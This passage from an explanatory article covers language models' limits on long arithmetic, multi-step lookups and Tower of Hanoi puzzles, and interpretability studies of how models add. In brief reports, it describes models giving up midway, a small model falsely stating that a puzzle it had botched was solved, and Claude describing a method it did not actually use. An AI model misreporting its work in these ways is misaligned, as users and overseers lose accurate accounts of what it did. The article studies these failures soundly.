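Newer models have replaced all of those in the Google study. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) tested several of these newer models on 31 October 2026, using sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits, with 20 problems at each length. The models ran with high reasoning settings and a limit of 32,768 tokens, including reasoning. The table shows how many problems some of them got exactly right.

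| Model | Sums of 10, 30 and 100 digits (60) | Sums of 300 digits (20) | Sums of 1,000 digits (20) | Products (120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60 | 18 | 19 | 120 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 | 19 | 17 | 120 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60 | 18 | 9 | 120 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59 | 18 | 2 | 120 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 50 | 0 | 0 | 99 |

The three strongest models made no mistakes on sums of up to 100 digits, the range in which the older models had failed. They also got every product right, including those of 20-digit numbers, whereas GPT-4 often failed at three digits in 2023. But the Google study, unlike this test, asked for just the answer, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from better models and how much from written reasoning. Twenty correct sums at one length are also compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%.

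Gemini 4 Argon ran out of tokens on 9 of the 13 problems it got wrong, and the token limit was also the main reason most of the open-weight models failed. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had plenty of tokens left when they gave their seven wrong answers, which differed from the correct sums in anywhere from 1 to 637 digits. A single missed carry usually changes one digit, so the largest of these errors must have another cause, perhaps a shifted or missing digit in the middle of the working.

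### What running code repairs

A simple way to avoid these errors is to let the model run a program. Bie and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, and it usually added the numbers with a short Python script. This was the only setup they tested whose accuracy did not drop significantly below 100% as the numbers got longer. The remaining errors occurred when the model did not use the tool or copied its result incorrectly.

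Mohsenvand tested a system on similar problems that gives a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, an external sheet for its arithmetic. The model works out each step from three cells of the sheet, while ordinary program code chooses which cells to show it next and records the results. The model solved all 220 problems in the comparison with the sheet, up from 23 for the original model without it.

The model also had to recognise when to use the sheet. Given four examples of how to do this, the original model used the sheet in only 81% of the cases that called for it. Further training raised that share to 99%, but the model still set up the wrong calculation in about 7% of word problems. Its accuracy on unseen school maths problems was also 5.8 percentage points below the original model's. Even with exact arithmetic, a model can therefore choose the wrong calculation, enter the wrong numbers or misuse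 the result.

*The Deterministic Horizon* argues that models need to hand long state-tracking tasks to tools too. A program can apply 64,000 swaps without error, but the model first has to turn the problem into correct instructions. For StateBench problems about people changing rooms, it would need to recognise that each move copies a location from one person to another. A correct answer from the program would show that the model can express the procedure in code, not that it can carry out the procedure inside the network.

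### Chaining lookups without writing anything down

Programs and written steps both give a model somewhere to store intermediate results. GPT-5, for instance, did much better on the theory tasks described earlier when it could write out its steps. Researchers test how much a model can do without either by asking it questions that depend on several facts in sequence and requiring an immediate answer.

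In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt tests models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The model must recall that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon, but it can write only "radon". The questions require two, three or four lookups, and Greenblatt designed them to be hard to answer by guessing or from memory of the whole combination.

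Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of questions with two lookups and 34% of those with three. Claude Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%, and the much older GPT-4 scored 9.7% and 3.9%. Every model was at or near chance on four lookups. Newer versions of these models have since come out, so these results do not show the current limit.

The scores for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4 come from a version of the test with the numbers 1 to 300 added after the question. These numbers contain no information about the answer, but they give the network more token positions at which to compute. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 60% to 46% on questions with two lookups and from 34% to 18% on questions with three. A model can therefore use extra tokens even when none of them records an intermediate step.

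Gemini's scores are less certain than the others because its reasoning cannot be switched off. Greenblatt started the model's response for it and marked any answer that came with visible reasoning as wrong. This may have lowered the scores, but there is also a small chance that hidden reasoning raised them.

Much of the difficulty seems to come from recalling facts from the weights. When Greenblatt put tables of all the possible facts for each lookup in the prompt, and repeated the problem and the tables, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered every question with two or three lookups and more than 75% of those with four. Putting facts in the prompt makes them available to every layer, so this result fits the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, in which a network's upper layers could not find facts that only the lower layers had learned to look up.

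Smaller models can struggle even with two lookups. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) asked models for a person's birth year, which they had to find through a second person without naming that second person. The models almost never failed when one lookup was enough. When they needed two, most did little better than guessing, and only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50% accuracy. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of that advantage.

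## What does a collapse on long puzzles prove?

A model that scores near zero on thousands of swaps may have no procedure for tracking them. Or it may have one but make occasional mistakes, run out of tokens or stop early. Researchers argued over these explanations after *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) reported that reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, fail completely on larger versions of simple puzzles.

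### Four puzzles

The team, based at Apple, used puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules:

- Tower of Hanoi. Move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk can never go on a smaller one.
- Checker Jumping. Red and blue checkers face each other in a row with one gap between them. Swap the two sides by sliding forward into the gap or jumping over one checker of the other colour.
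- River Crossing. Actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor can be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- Blocks World. Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order, moving only the top block of a stack.

The researchers mainly tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and compared them with versions that do not reason before answering. The models had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, of up to 64,000 tokens each. A simulator checked every move, and an attempt failed if any move was illegal.

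The versions without reasoning did as well or better on the smallest puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond some size, which was around seven to nine disks in Tower of Hanoi, every model scored close to zero. The reasoning grew longer as the puzzles grew, then became shorter near the collapse, although the models mostly had plenty of tokens left. Supplying an algorithm for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lack general problem-solving abilities beyond a certain complexity.

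### A constant error rate also produces a cliff

To move *n* disks, you move the top *n* − 1 out of the way, move the largest, then put the others back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives a minimum of 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1. With the formula for independent errors described earlier, we can calculate how often a model with a constant reliability per move would succeed:

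| Disks | Moves | Success at 99.9% per move | Success at 99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 0.003% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 1.7% | practically 0% |

Each extra disk roughly squares the chance of success. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, its chance of solving the puzzle falls from 73% with five disks to 8% with eight, even though it is just as accurate on each move.

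A sudden fall in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the right procedure. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine puzzles, including Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping and River Crossing. The models included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer versions have since replaced. Accuracy often dropped by more than 50% past some level of difficulty. The researchers took abrupt drops as a sign of brittle heuristics because they expected accuracy to decline gradually under real algorithmic reasoning. But they also give the formula for independent errors, which predicts an abrupt drop in Tower of Hanoi even for a model that uses the right method.

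A constant error rate doesn't fully explain the original results either. With 10 disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made its first error at around move 100, which suggests an error rate of about 1%. At that rate it should have solved only 73% of five-disk puzzles, but it solved nearly all of them. With 12 disks it sometimes failed before move 50. The model must have been less reliable per move on larger puzzles, even near the start of the solution.

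### Errors that build up

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, varied the number of moves while keeping the number of disks at ten, by asking for only the first *c* moves. They gave the disks random labels so that a memorised solution would not work. They also supplied a simple rule, in which the position of the rightmost 1 in the binary move number shows which disk to move. Move 12 is 1100, where the rightmost 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves.

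Accuracy still collapsed as *c* increased. Raju and Netrapalli suggest that small errors in attention build up over a long text until they are large enough to change a token. In one simple case of their model, accuracy is

1 − *e*<sup>−1/(*rc*²)</sup>,

where *r* measures the noise. Suppose that a model solves 63% of problems of some length. This formula predicts 98% at half that length and 22% at twice the length, while a constant error rate predicts 80% and 40%. Accuracy therefore stays high for longer and then falls more steeply.

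The full formula fitted the Tower of Hanoi results well, which supports the idea that errors build up. It does not establish that they build up in attention, because the evidence consists of accuracy scores and the formula has two adjustable parameters.

Shojaee and colleagues had tried to rule out a related explanation, that long answers fail because the software picks each token partly at random. They made DeepSeek-R1 always produce its most probable token, and it still collapsed, at eight disks instead of nine. This removes the randomness in choosing tokens, but the model will still produce a wrong token if errors inside the network make that token the most probable one.

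### Output limits and impossible puzzles

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, argues that the design of the tests caused the collapse. One objection is that the longest solutions exceed the token limit. At about ten tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes 41,000 tokens and a 13-disk solution takes 82,000, which is too many. Shojaee and colleagues removed puzzles with more than 12 disks from their revised paper. But an eight-disk solution takes only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit.

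*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether long answers cause the failure by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position the previous moves had reached. The model still had trouble from about eight disks, so long answers were not the only problem. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They often made only legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

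Lawsen also pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people. The original study still counted the models as failing these puzzles. The revised paper leaves them out. It also no longer asks for the shortest solution in Blocks World, which can be much harder to find than a longer one.

The remaining River Crossing results are harder to dismiss. Most models already failed with three pairs and a boat for two, which takes only 11 crossings. A model would have to get about 24% of its moves wrong for occasional slips to reduce its success to 5% over 11 moves, so these models had no reliable way of solving the puzzle.

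This was not true of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had little difficulty with boats for two. It could also take 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which requires 197 crossings but only a simple routine in which one pair ferries the others across, one pair at a time. The model did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. The number of moves was therefore a poor guide to difficulty.

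### Writing a program and stopping early

Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. The models did very well, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data and that they wanted to test the models' own reasoning. As with the swap problems, a correct program doesn't show that the model could carry out all 32,767 moves itself.

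A model may also decline to write out every move. Lawsen quotes one that wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." A simulator would count the unfinished answer as a failure even if every move listed was correct.

Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, measured how often this happens. They gave six models 270 Tower of Hanoi problems with up to 12 disks and used other language models to check the reasoning for statements that the task was too long. For the two main models in the original study, they classed 73% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures and 66% of DeepSeek-R1's as giving up. The figure was 11% for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

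Models giving up could help explain why their reasoning became shorter on the hardest puzzles. But Shojaee and colleagues analysed only responses that included a list of moves in the right format, and when they checked those lists with a simulator, they found early errors in many of them.

A model that gives up on a puzzle might have failed even if it had continued. Igbinedion and colleagues trained a small model, gpt-oss-20b, on successful solutions that did not mention running out of space. On seven-disk puzzles, the measured rate of statements about running out of space fell from 63% to 34%, but the number of correct solutions out of 30 rose only from one to two.

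Some answers contain both illegal moves and an early stop. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), the small model Qwen3-4B attempted a seven-disk puzzle that takes at least 127 moves to solve. It made 22 correct moves, then put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3. It made more invalid moves and stopped at move 63, stating that all the disks had reached the target peg.

### Why supplying the algorithm did not help

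The models probably already knew the Tower of Hanoi algorithm, since they could write a program for it. Putting it in the prompt would then add little, and the fact that they did no better with it there suggests that their difficulty was in carrying it out.

For Checker Jumping, Shojaee and colleagues gave models a search algorithm that tries every legal move and goes back when it reaches a dead end. The algorithm doesn't specify which move to make, and following it by hand could take far more steps than the solution. So the lack of improvement is weak evidence that models cannot follow an algorithm.

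In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) instead supplied a rule for finding a correct move from the current position and asked for one move at a time, along with the resulting board. With this help, o4-mini made most of its errors in writing the new board and few in choosing the move.

### Do earlier errors cause later ones?

The running-total test by Sinha and colleagues, described earlier, also measures execution separately from planning, because the prompt supplies both the plan and the numbers. Without written reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the smaller models they tested, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 rounds without an error.

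Earlier mistakes caused some of the later ones, even in large models. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at round 100 when all the previous totals were correct, but their accuracy fell as the researchers inserted more wrong totals. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer may have escaped the effect because their reasoning did not refer to their previous answers.

This feedback can make a model look as if it has lost the method when it has only been misled by its own mistakes. It can't directly explain the Tower of Hanoi failures, because the first illegal move fails the puzzle and no earlier illegal move in the list could have caused it. Mistakes in the reasoning before the list might have contributed. Sinha and colleagues changed only earlier answers, so they did not test whether a mistake within a long piece of reasoning makes the next one more likely.

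### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the small model GPT-4.1 mini to complete a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each request gave the model the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked only for the next move and the resulting position. The model did not write out long reasoning or use tools.

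The system requested several answers for each move and accepted one when it was three votes ahead of every other answer. It also discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were more likely to be wrong.

If each answer is correct with probability *p* and there is only one competing wrong answer, the probability that the correct one wins by *k* votes is

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>).

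The model's error rate was roughly one in 1,000 per move. Without voting, its chance of making over a million correct moves in a row would be about 10<sup>−456</sup>. If a move must lead by three votes to be accepted, the chance of accepting a wrong one is about one in a billion, and the chance of solving the whole puzzle is about 99.9%. These estimates assume that errors are independent.

The model applied a given rule to a given position with few errors, and its error rate did not increase much with the number of disks. This shows that a model with no chance of finishing a long puzzle alone can still be good at every step. Because the surrounding system kept track of the position and corrected mistakes, the result doesn't show that the model could plan the solution or keep track of the disks by itself.

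### When voting fails

Voting worked less well when Pushkin and Abbé tried it on Checker Jumping. In Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any move. In Checker Jumping, it was almost zero on most moves but over 50% on a few. More votes don't help with those moves, because the wrong answer usually wins.

These errors tended to involve long rows of one colour. When another red checker joined a long row of red ones, o4-mini often left one out. GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue checker to a long row of blue ones. With 12 checkers of each colour, o4-mini solved none of the puzzles when predicting one move at a time, and 16% with voting. Asking it to predict eight moves ahead when its answers disagreed, and combining the overlapping predictions, raised its success rate to 56%.

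The model could therefore handle some of the difficult positions when it approached them differently. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers might also help, as numbering the disks seems to in Tower of Hanoi, but they did not test this.

### Evidence of a missing procedure

A better test would give the model a position from the middle of a puzzle and ask for only the next move. This would largely rule out token limits and a tendency to avoid long answers as explanations for failure, and the model would not have to remember the position. The test would also include positions that do not occur in the standard solution.

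Repeating each question would then help separate random slips from systematic errors. A model that slips at random on 1% of moves is very unlikely to give the same wrong answer in most of 20 attempts. If a model does repeat a wrong answer that often on every position of a certain kind, its method probably does not cover that kind. The tester should also change the notation, since a model that fails only with long rows of identical letters may be miscopying the letters rather than misapplying the rules of the puzzle.

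Accumulated noise would not by itself make accuracy vary erratically with the length of a problem, so an erratic pattern is better evidence of an unreliable procedure than a smooth fall to zero. In Raju and Netrapalli's experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on ordinary addition varied erratically with the length of the numbers, and their formula did not fit. When they told the model to follow a particular digit-by-digit method, the formula did fit. They suggest that the model had been using different methods for different lengths.

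## What happens inside a model that gets the sum right?

Raju and Netrapalli suggested, from accuracy scores alone, that Gemini 2.5 Pro uses different methods for numbers of different lengths. Researchers who have a model's weights can check such ideas more directly, because they can record every value the network computes while it adds. But there are millions of these values, and none is labeled with what it represents.

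### How researchers read a network

Much of this work concerns neurons, the thousands of small units that make up each feed-forward step. A neuron activates when the vector it receives contains a certain pattern, and then adds its own contribution to that vector.

A probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to predict one quantity from a network's internal vectors. If a probe can predict the correct sum from the vector at the equals sign, that vector contains enough information to work out the sum, but the network may never use this information.

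Activation patching tests whether a model's answer depends on a particular part of its internal state. Researchers run the model on 21 + 17 and save that part. They then run the model on 226 − 68 and swap in the saved part. If the output moves from 158 towards 38, the answer depends on what that part contains. Ablation is a cruder test, in which researchers set part of the network to zero or to its average value and see what the model can no longer do.

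Researchers can use these tests to look for a circuit, a small set of components that does a task nearly as well as the whole network. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers at Anthropic train a substitute for the feed-forward steps. The substitute consists of features, units that are rarely active and often respond to one recognisable pattern. An attribution graph maps how these features influenced one another and led to one particular output. Because the graph describes the substitute, the researchers check it by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

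### Two paths to 95

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. The researchers found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum. In this path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a total near 92. The other path handles only the last digits. It includes a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and this feature promotes answers that end in 5. Together, the two paths lead to 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

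In this simplified picture, the model gets the tens digit from the estimate instead of carrying a 1. This works as long as the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. If it were further away, another number with the right last digit would be closer to the estimate.

The last-digit feature works like the table of single-digit sums that children memorise, and the model also uses it outside arithmetic problems. In one text, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year is 1959 plus the volume number, or 1995, and the same feature was active. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998. The model has therefore not just memorised the answer to 36 + 59.

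### The model's description of its method

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced how the model produced the answer in this conversation and found the same features as before, so it had not switched to the method it described.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to differences in how the model learned the two skills. It learned to explain addition by imitating people's written explanations. It learned to add because training adjusted its weights until they produced correct sums, and no text describes the resulting method. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, says only that the mismatch "may reflect" this difference. The explanation is plausible, but neither account tests it with an experiment.

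Claude's description is a valid way to derive 95, but it doesn't match how Claude computed it. A model's account of its own method is therefore poor evidence of that method. But Claude wrote this account after it had answered, so the case doesn't show that steps written before an answer play no part in producing it. The case also covers only one model and short sums that the model answered immediately. The same model might carry digits when it writes out its work.

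### Addition by rotation

Other researchers have described the computation in terms of circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, three models with public weights. They found that the internal vector for a number lies on a kind of helix. One part of the vector grows steadily with the number, while other parts go round circles, completing a turn every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. On a circle with period *T*, the number *a* is at the angle 2π*a*/*T*, so a network can add two numbers by adding their angles:

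2π*a*/*T* + 2π*b*/*T* = 2π(*a* + *b*)/*T*.

The circle with period 10 is like a clock with ten hours. The number 36 is at 6 o'clock, and adding 59 moves the hand forward nine hours, past the top to 5. This gives the last digit of 95 without a carry. On the circle with period 100, moving 59 steps forward from 36 ends at 95.

The researchers tested this account by patching an idealised helix into GPT-J in place of the model's own vector for a number. The helix affected the answer almost as much as the model's own vector did, scoring 7.2 against 8.3 on their scale. It was a less complete description for some other tasks, including division and multiplication. It also doesn't guarantee correct addition, since GPT-J got only 80.5% of sums of two numbers below 100 right, compared with 98% for Llama 3.1 8B.

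In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced part of this computation in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. Removing them reduced the model's accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%. When the researchers instead removed all the other neurons in the layer, accuracy was still 86%.

The 28 neurons form groups, one for each circle. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary of the same research by the company Goodfire, uses 6 + 8 as an example. The group for period 2 computes the sum's remainder when divided by 2, which is 0. The groups for periods 5 and 10 do the same for division by 5 and 10, and both get 4. Together with the larger circles, these remainders identify 14.

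Llama uses the same neurons to answer questions about dates. For "six months after August", it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues copied the part of the model's internal state that represented the sum in questions like this into ordinary addition problems. In more than 60% of cases, the model wrote the sum from the date question, such as 14, or that sum plus 100.

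### Heuristics and digit circuits

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, concluded instead that four models, including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. Each heuristic is a simple rule that favours certain answers. For example, one neuron in Llama 3 8B is active for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and it makes answers in that range more likely. For 226 − 68, it makes 158 more likely along with many wrong answers, and other neurons narrow the choice.

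The researchers used patching to find a circuit that accounted for 96% of Llama 3 8B's performance on the four basic operations. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough, and the researchers matched 91% of these neurons to rules they defined. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 points, from 95%. The remaining rules often still produced the right answer.

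On average, more of the heuristic neurons applied to problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, so the errors did not come from a shortage of rules. But the neurons' total support for the correct answer was slightly weaker on the problems it got wrong.

In a third description, separate groups of neurons produce the units, tens and hundreds digits. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for these groups in *Modular Arithmetic*. They ran a model on 347 + 231, which is 578, and replaced the activity of its units group with the activity from 261 + 512, which is 773. If the group controls only the units digit, the answer should become 573.

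In Llama 3 8B, the answer changed exactly as intended in 51% of tests on the units, 33% on the tens and 68.5% on the hundreds. The rates for the larger Llama 3 70B were lower, at 24%, 15% and 33.5%. The groups clearly affect particular digits but don't fully control them.

### Where the carry goes

None of these sums involved a carry, so Baeumel and colleagues ran a separate test in Llama 3 8B. They replaced the units activity for 347 + 231 with that from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry. If the units group also controlled the carry, the answer would have changed from 578 to 582. Instead, the replacement mainly favoured 572, which suggests that another part of the network handles carries.

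In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) found a method much closer to the schoolbook one in small two-layer transformers trained only on three-digit addition. The first layer adds the digits in each column and separates totals below 10 from those of 10 or more. Attention in the second layer determines which columns receive a carry, and the final feed-forward step adds the 1.

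Ablation supports this division of labour. Without the final feed-forward step, the networks still got most columns right if no carry entered them. But when a carry should have entered the hundreds from the tens, they got the hundreds digit right only 14% of the time, and otherwise it was exactly 1 too low.

A larger model that writes one digit at a time seems to represent the carry less cleanly. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers. This is the source of the explanation mentioned earlier, that a network represents the incoming carry as a continuous quantity and rounds it down. Wen and colleagues call this quantity the carry potential, Φ. They model the network's estimate of it as the true value plus random noise with a standard deviation of *σ*. If *δ* is the fractional part of Φ, the probability of a carry that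 is wrong by 1 is

*Q*(*δ*/*σ*) + *Q*((1 − *δ*)/*σ*),

where *Q*(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds *x*. The researchers estimate *σ* at about 0.05. At that noise level, the error rate is practically zero when Φ is 0.5, about 2% when it is 0.9 and 42% when it is 0.99. The model's real errors followed a similar pattern, with peaks near whole numbers.

They also pushed the internal vector in the direction associated with a larger or smaller carry. Vectors near a boundary switched to a different digit with a smaller push than vectors far from one, as the theory predicts.

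### How much do the accounts conflict?

| Study | Models | Numbers added | Answer written as | Proposed method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 to 99 | One token | Rough estimate plus exact last digit |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | 0 to 99 | One token | Rotation on several circles |
| Feucht and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 1 to 100 | One token | Separate sums for each circle |
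| Nikankin and colleagues | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and 70B | Up to 1,000 in Llama 3 8B | One token | Many independent heuristics |
| Baeumel and colleagues | Llama 3 8B and 70B, OLMo 2 7B, Gemma 2 9B | Three digits | One token; single digits in Gemma | Separate circuits for each digit |
| Wen and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Three numbers of ten digits | Single digits | Column sums plus a noisy carry |
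| Kruthoff | Small two-layer transformers | Up to three digits | Single digits | Schoolbook carrying |

Some of these accounts seem to describe the same thing at different levels. A circle with period 10 gives the last digit, as do Claude's last-digit path and the units circuit. When Baeumel and colleagues looked at the neurons most strongly linked to each digit, they found many that resembled heuristics. For example, a neuron active for results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds circuit, and one active for even results belonged to the units circuit. The check was small and qualitative, but it suggests that some heuristics are parts of the digit circuits.

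The 28 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B show how heuristics could also add up to a rotation. One of the period-5 neurons combines a signal for starting values that are multiples of 5 with a signal for offsets that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. That looks like a narrow rule on its own, but the contributions of all the period-5 neurons add up to a vector that points to the right place on the circle.

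The disagreement over whether the whole system counts as an algorithm is harder to resolve. Differences between models can't explain it, because Nikankin et al. and Kantamneni and Tegmark both studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. They may disagree partly because they tested different ranges of numbers and operations, and partly because they measured different things. For example, a smooth rotation could describe the average behaviour well even if individual neurons fail to respond to some of the sums they should cover.

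Estimates of how many neurons are involved also differ greatly. The studies found 28 neurons in one layer, about 200 in each later layer, and digit circuits that together contained around 60% of each layer's neurons in Llama 3 8B. These figures depend heavily on the threshold for including a neuron. The figure of 28 also covers only one layer, and the ablation tests left the rest of the network intact.

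Tokenisation explains much of the difference in how models handle carries. A model that writes 578 as a single token has to compute the whole answer in one pass, and it can do this by rotation or estimation without an explicit carry. A model that writes one digit at a time starts with the 5, so at that step it only has to work out the hundreds digit, including any carry from the tens. Baeumel and colleagues found the second pattern in Gemma 2 9B, which writes single digits. Just before the model wrote the hundreds digit, it had a large hundreds circuit, a smaller and briefer tens circuit, and no units circuit. They suggest the tens circuit checks for a carry.

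Training also affects how a model handles carries. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* reports that a small multiplication model formed an explicit representation of the carry when its training format had a space before each answer digit, and that it used these spaces to store the incoming carries. The paper argues that this is compatible with the findings on large models, whose training data never required them to learn systematic carrying.

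### Which methods would work on longer numbers?

Most of this evidence comes from numbers that fit in one token. GPT-J has single tokens for numbers up to 361, and Llama 3 for numbers up to 999. To add longer numbers, a model has to match up groups of digits and pass carries between the groups. The circuits that add one-token numbers could do part of this work, but the experiments did not test whether the models can connect them correctly.

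The circles have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, so 14 and 114 are at the same point on every circle, and another part of the network has to supply the hundreds. This overlap may be why the patched date questions sometimes produced a sum that was too large by exactly 100.

Claude's two paths would need a more precise estimate as the numbers get longer. The estimate must be off by less than 5, which is about 5% of the sum for 36 + 59 but about one part in two billion for two ten-digit numbers. The model could instead add a few digits at a time, but it would then have to carry from one group of digits to the next.

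A continuous carry can in principle represent sums of any length, but noise makes it too imprecise to do so reliably. In a sum of two numbers, each extra column that totals 9 brings the carry potential closer to 1, so with noise of 0.05 the model would often fail when the answer depends on a carry from several columns away. This fits the close-carry errors of larger models. Wen and colleagues also suggest that the noise comes partly from attention spreading over long inputs, in which case it could grow with the length of the sum.

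Kruthoff's networks carry digits much as people do, but after training on three-digit sums they got only 10% to 15% of six-digit sums right, even though their input had room for the extra digits. The network that Kruthoff examined most closely had all the parts of the carrying method partway through training, when its accuracy on six-digit sums was relatively high. It then lost its ability to add six-digit numbers as it specialised in three-digit sums.

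Including just 100 six-digit sums in the training data made a network almost perfect at adding six-digit numbers. Like the few extra examples in the letter-cipher experiments, this suggests that the network had learned a general method, but it is not evidence that the network could add seven-digit numbers.

### The right attention pattern can also break down

Spiegel, Štefánik and colleagues measured this kind of breakdown in a larger model in *Attend or Perish* (2025). For each step of six tasks, they worked out which earlier tokens any correct method would need. For instance, to write the third symbol of a reversed string, a model needs the third symbol from the end of the original. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on each task and measured what share of its attention went to the necessary tokens.

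| Task | Accuracy within training range | Accuracy outside it | Attention to necessary tokens within range | Attention outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a string | 96% | 54% | 8.4% | 4.5% |
| Adding several long numbers | 97% | 1.6% | 13.8% | 7.8% |
| Long multiplication | 86% | 0% | 4.3% | 2.6% |
| Tracking stored bits | 100% | 99% | 18.5% | 14.6% |
| Translating symbols with a key | 100% | 0% | 16.7% | 3.8% |
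| Counting upwards | 100% | 66% | 44.3% | 37.7% |

Spiegel and colleagues conclude that the model learned a seemingly correct algorithm for familiar inputs but had trouble applying it to longer ones. The evidence that the original algorithm was correct is weak, because most of the attention went to other tokens even within the training range. The decline outside that range is clearer and occurred in every task.

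Some decline is to be expected from the way attention works. The weight on a token is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its score. Suppose that one token matters and its score is 5 points higher than that of each other token. Among *n* tokens, it receives a weight of

1 / (1 + (*n* − 1)*e*<sup>−5</sup>).

The right token receives 84% of the attention in a 30-token input but only 33% in a 300-token input, although the network still identifies it correctly. Longer inputs can therefore weaken a correct pattern even when the scores stay the same. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) presents a redesigned attention layer that stays accurate on larger inputs. On one task where ordinary attention is known to fail, the layer was still correct on inputs a thousand times larger than those used in training.

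Dilution doesn't explain all the errors that Spiegel and colleagues found. On unfamiliar inputs for string reversal and counting, the model paid less attention to the necessary tokens when it was wrong than when it was right. But in tracking stored bits, these tokens received 38% of attention when the model was wrong and 19% when it was right. In those errors, the model had apparently found the right information but used it incorrectly.

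The measurement combines attention from all the layers but ignores the feed-forward steps, which can change or discard what attention has collected. A model may also attend to irrelevant tokens and still get the sum right if those tokens have little effect on the result. The measurement is therefore better at showing that a model lacks a correct procedure than at showing that it has one.

### What these methods can miss

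Circuits and graphs explain only part of what a model does. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. Even for the successes, the graphs capture only a small fraction of the computation. According to Anthropic, a person needs a few hours to interpret the graph for a prompt of only tens of words. The method is therefore hard to apply to the long reasoning of current models.

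In their patching experiments, Nikankin and colleagues, like Kantamneni and Tegmark, used only problems that the models answered correctly. This removes noise, but it also means that the circuits they found explain the models' correct answers better than their mistakes.

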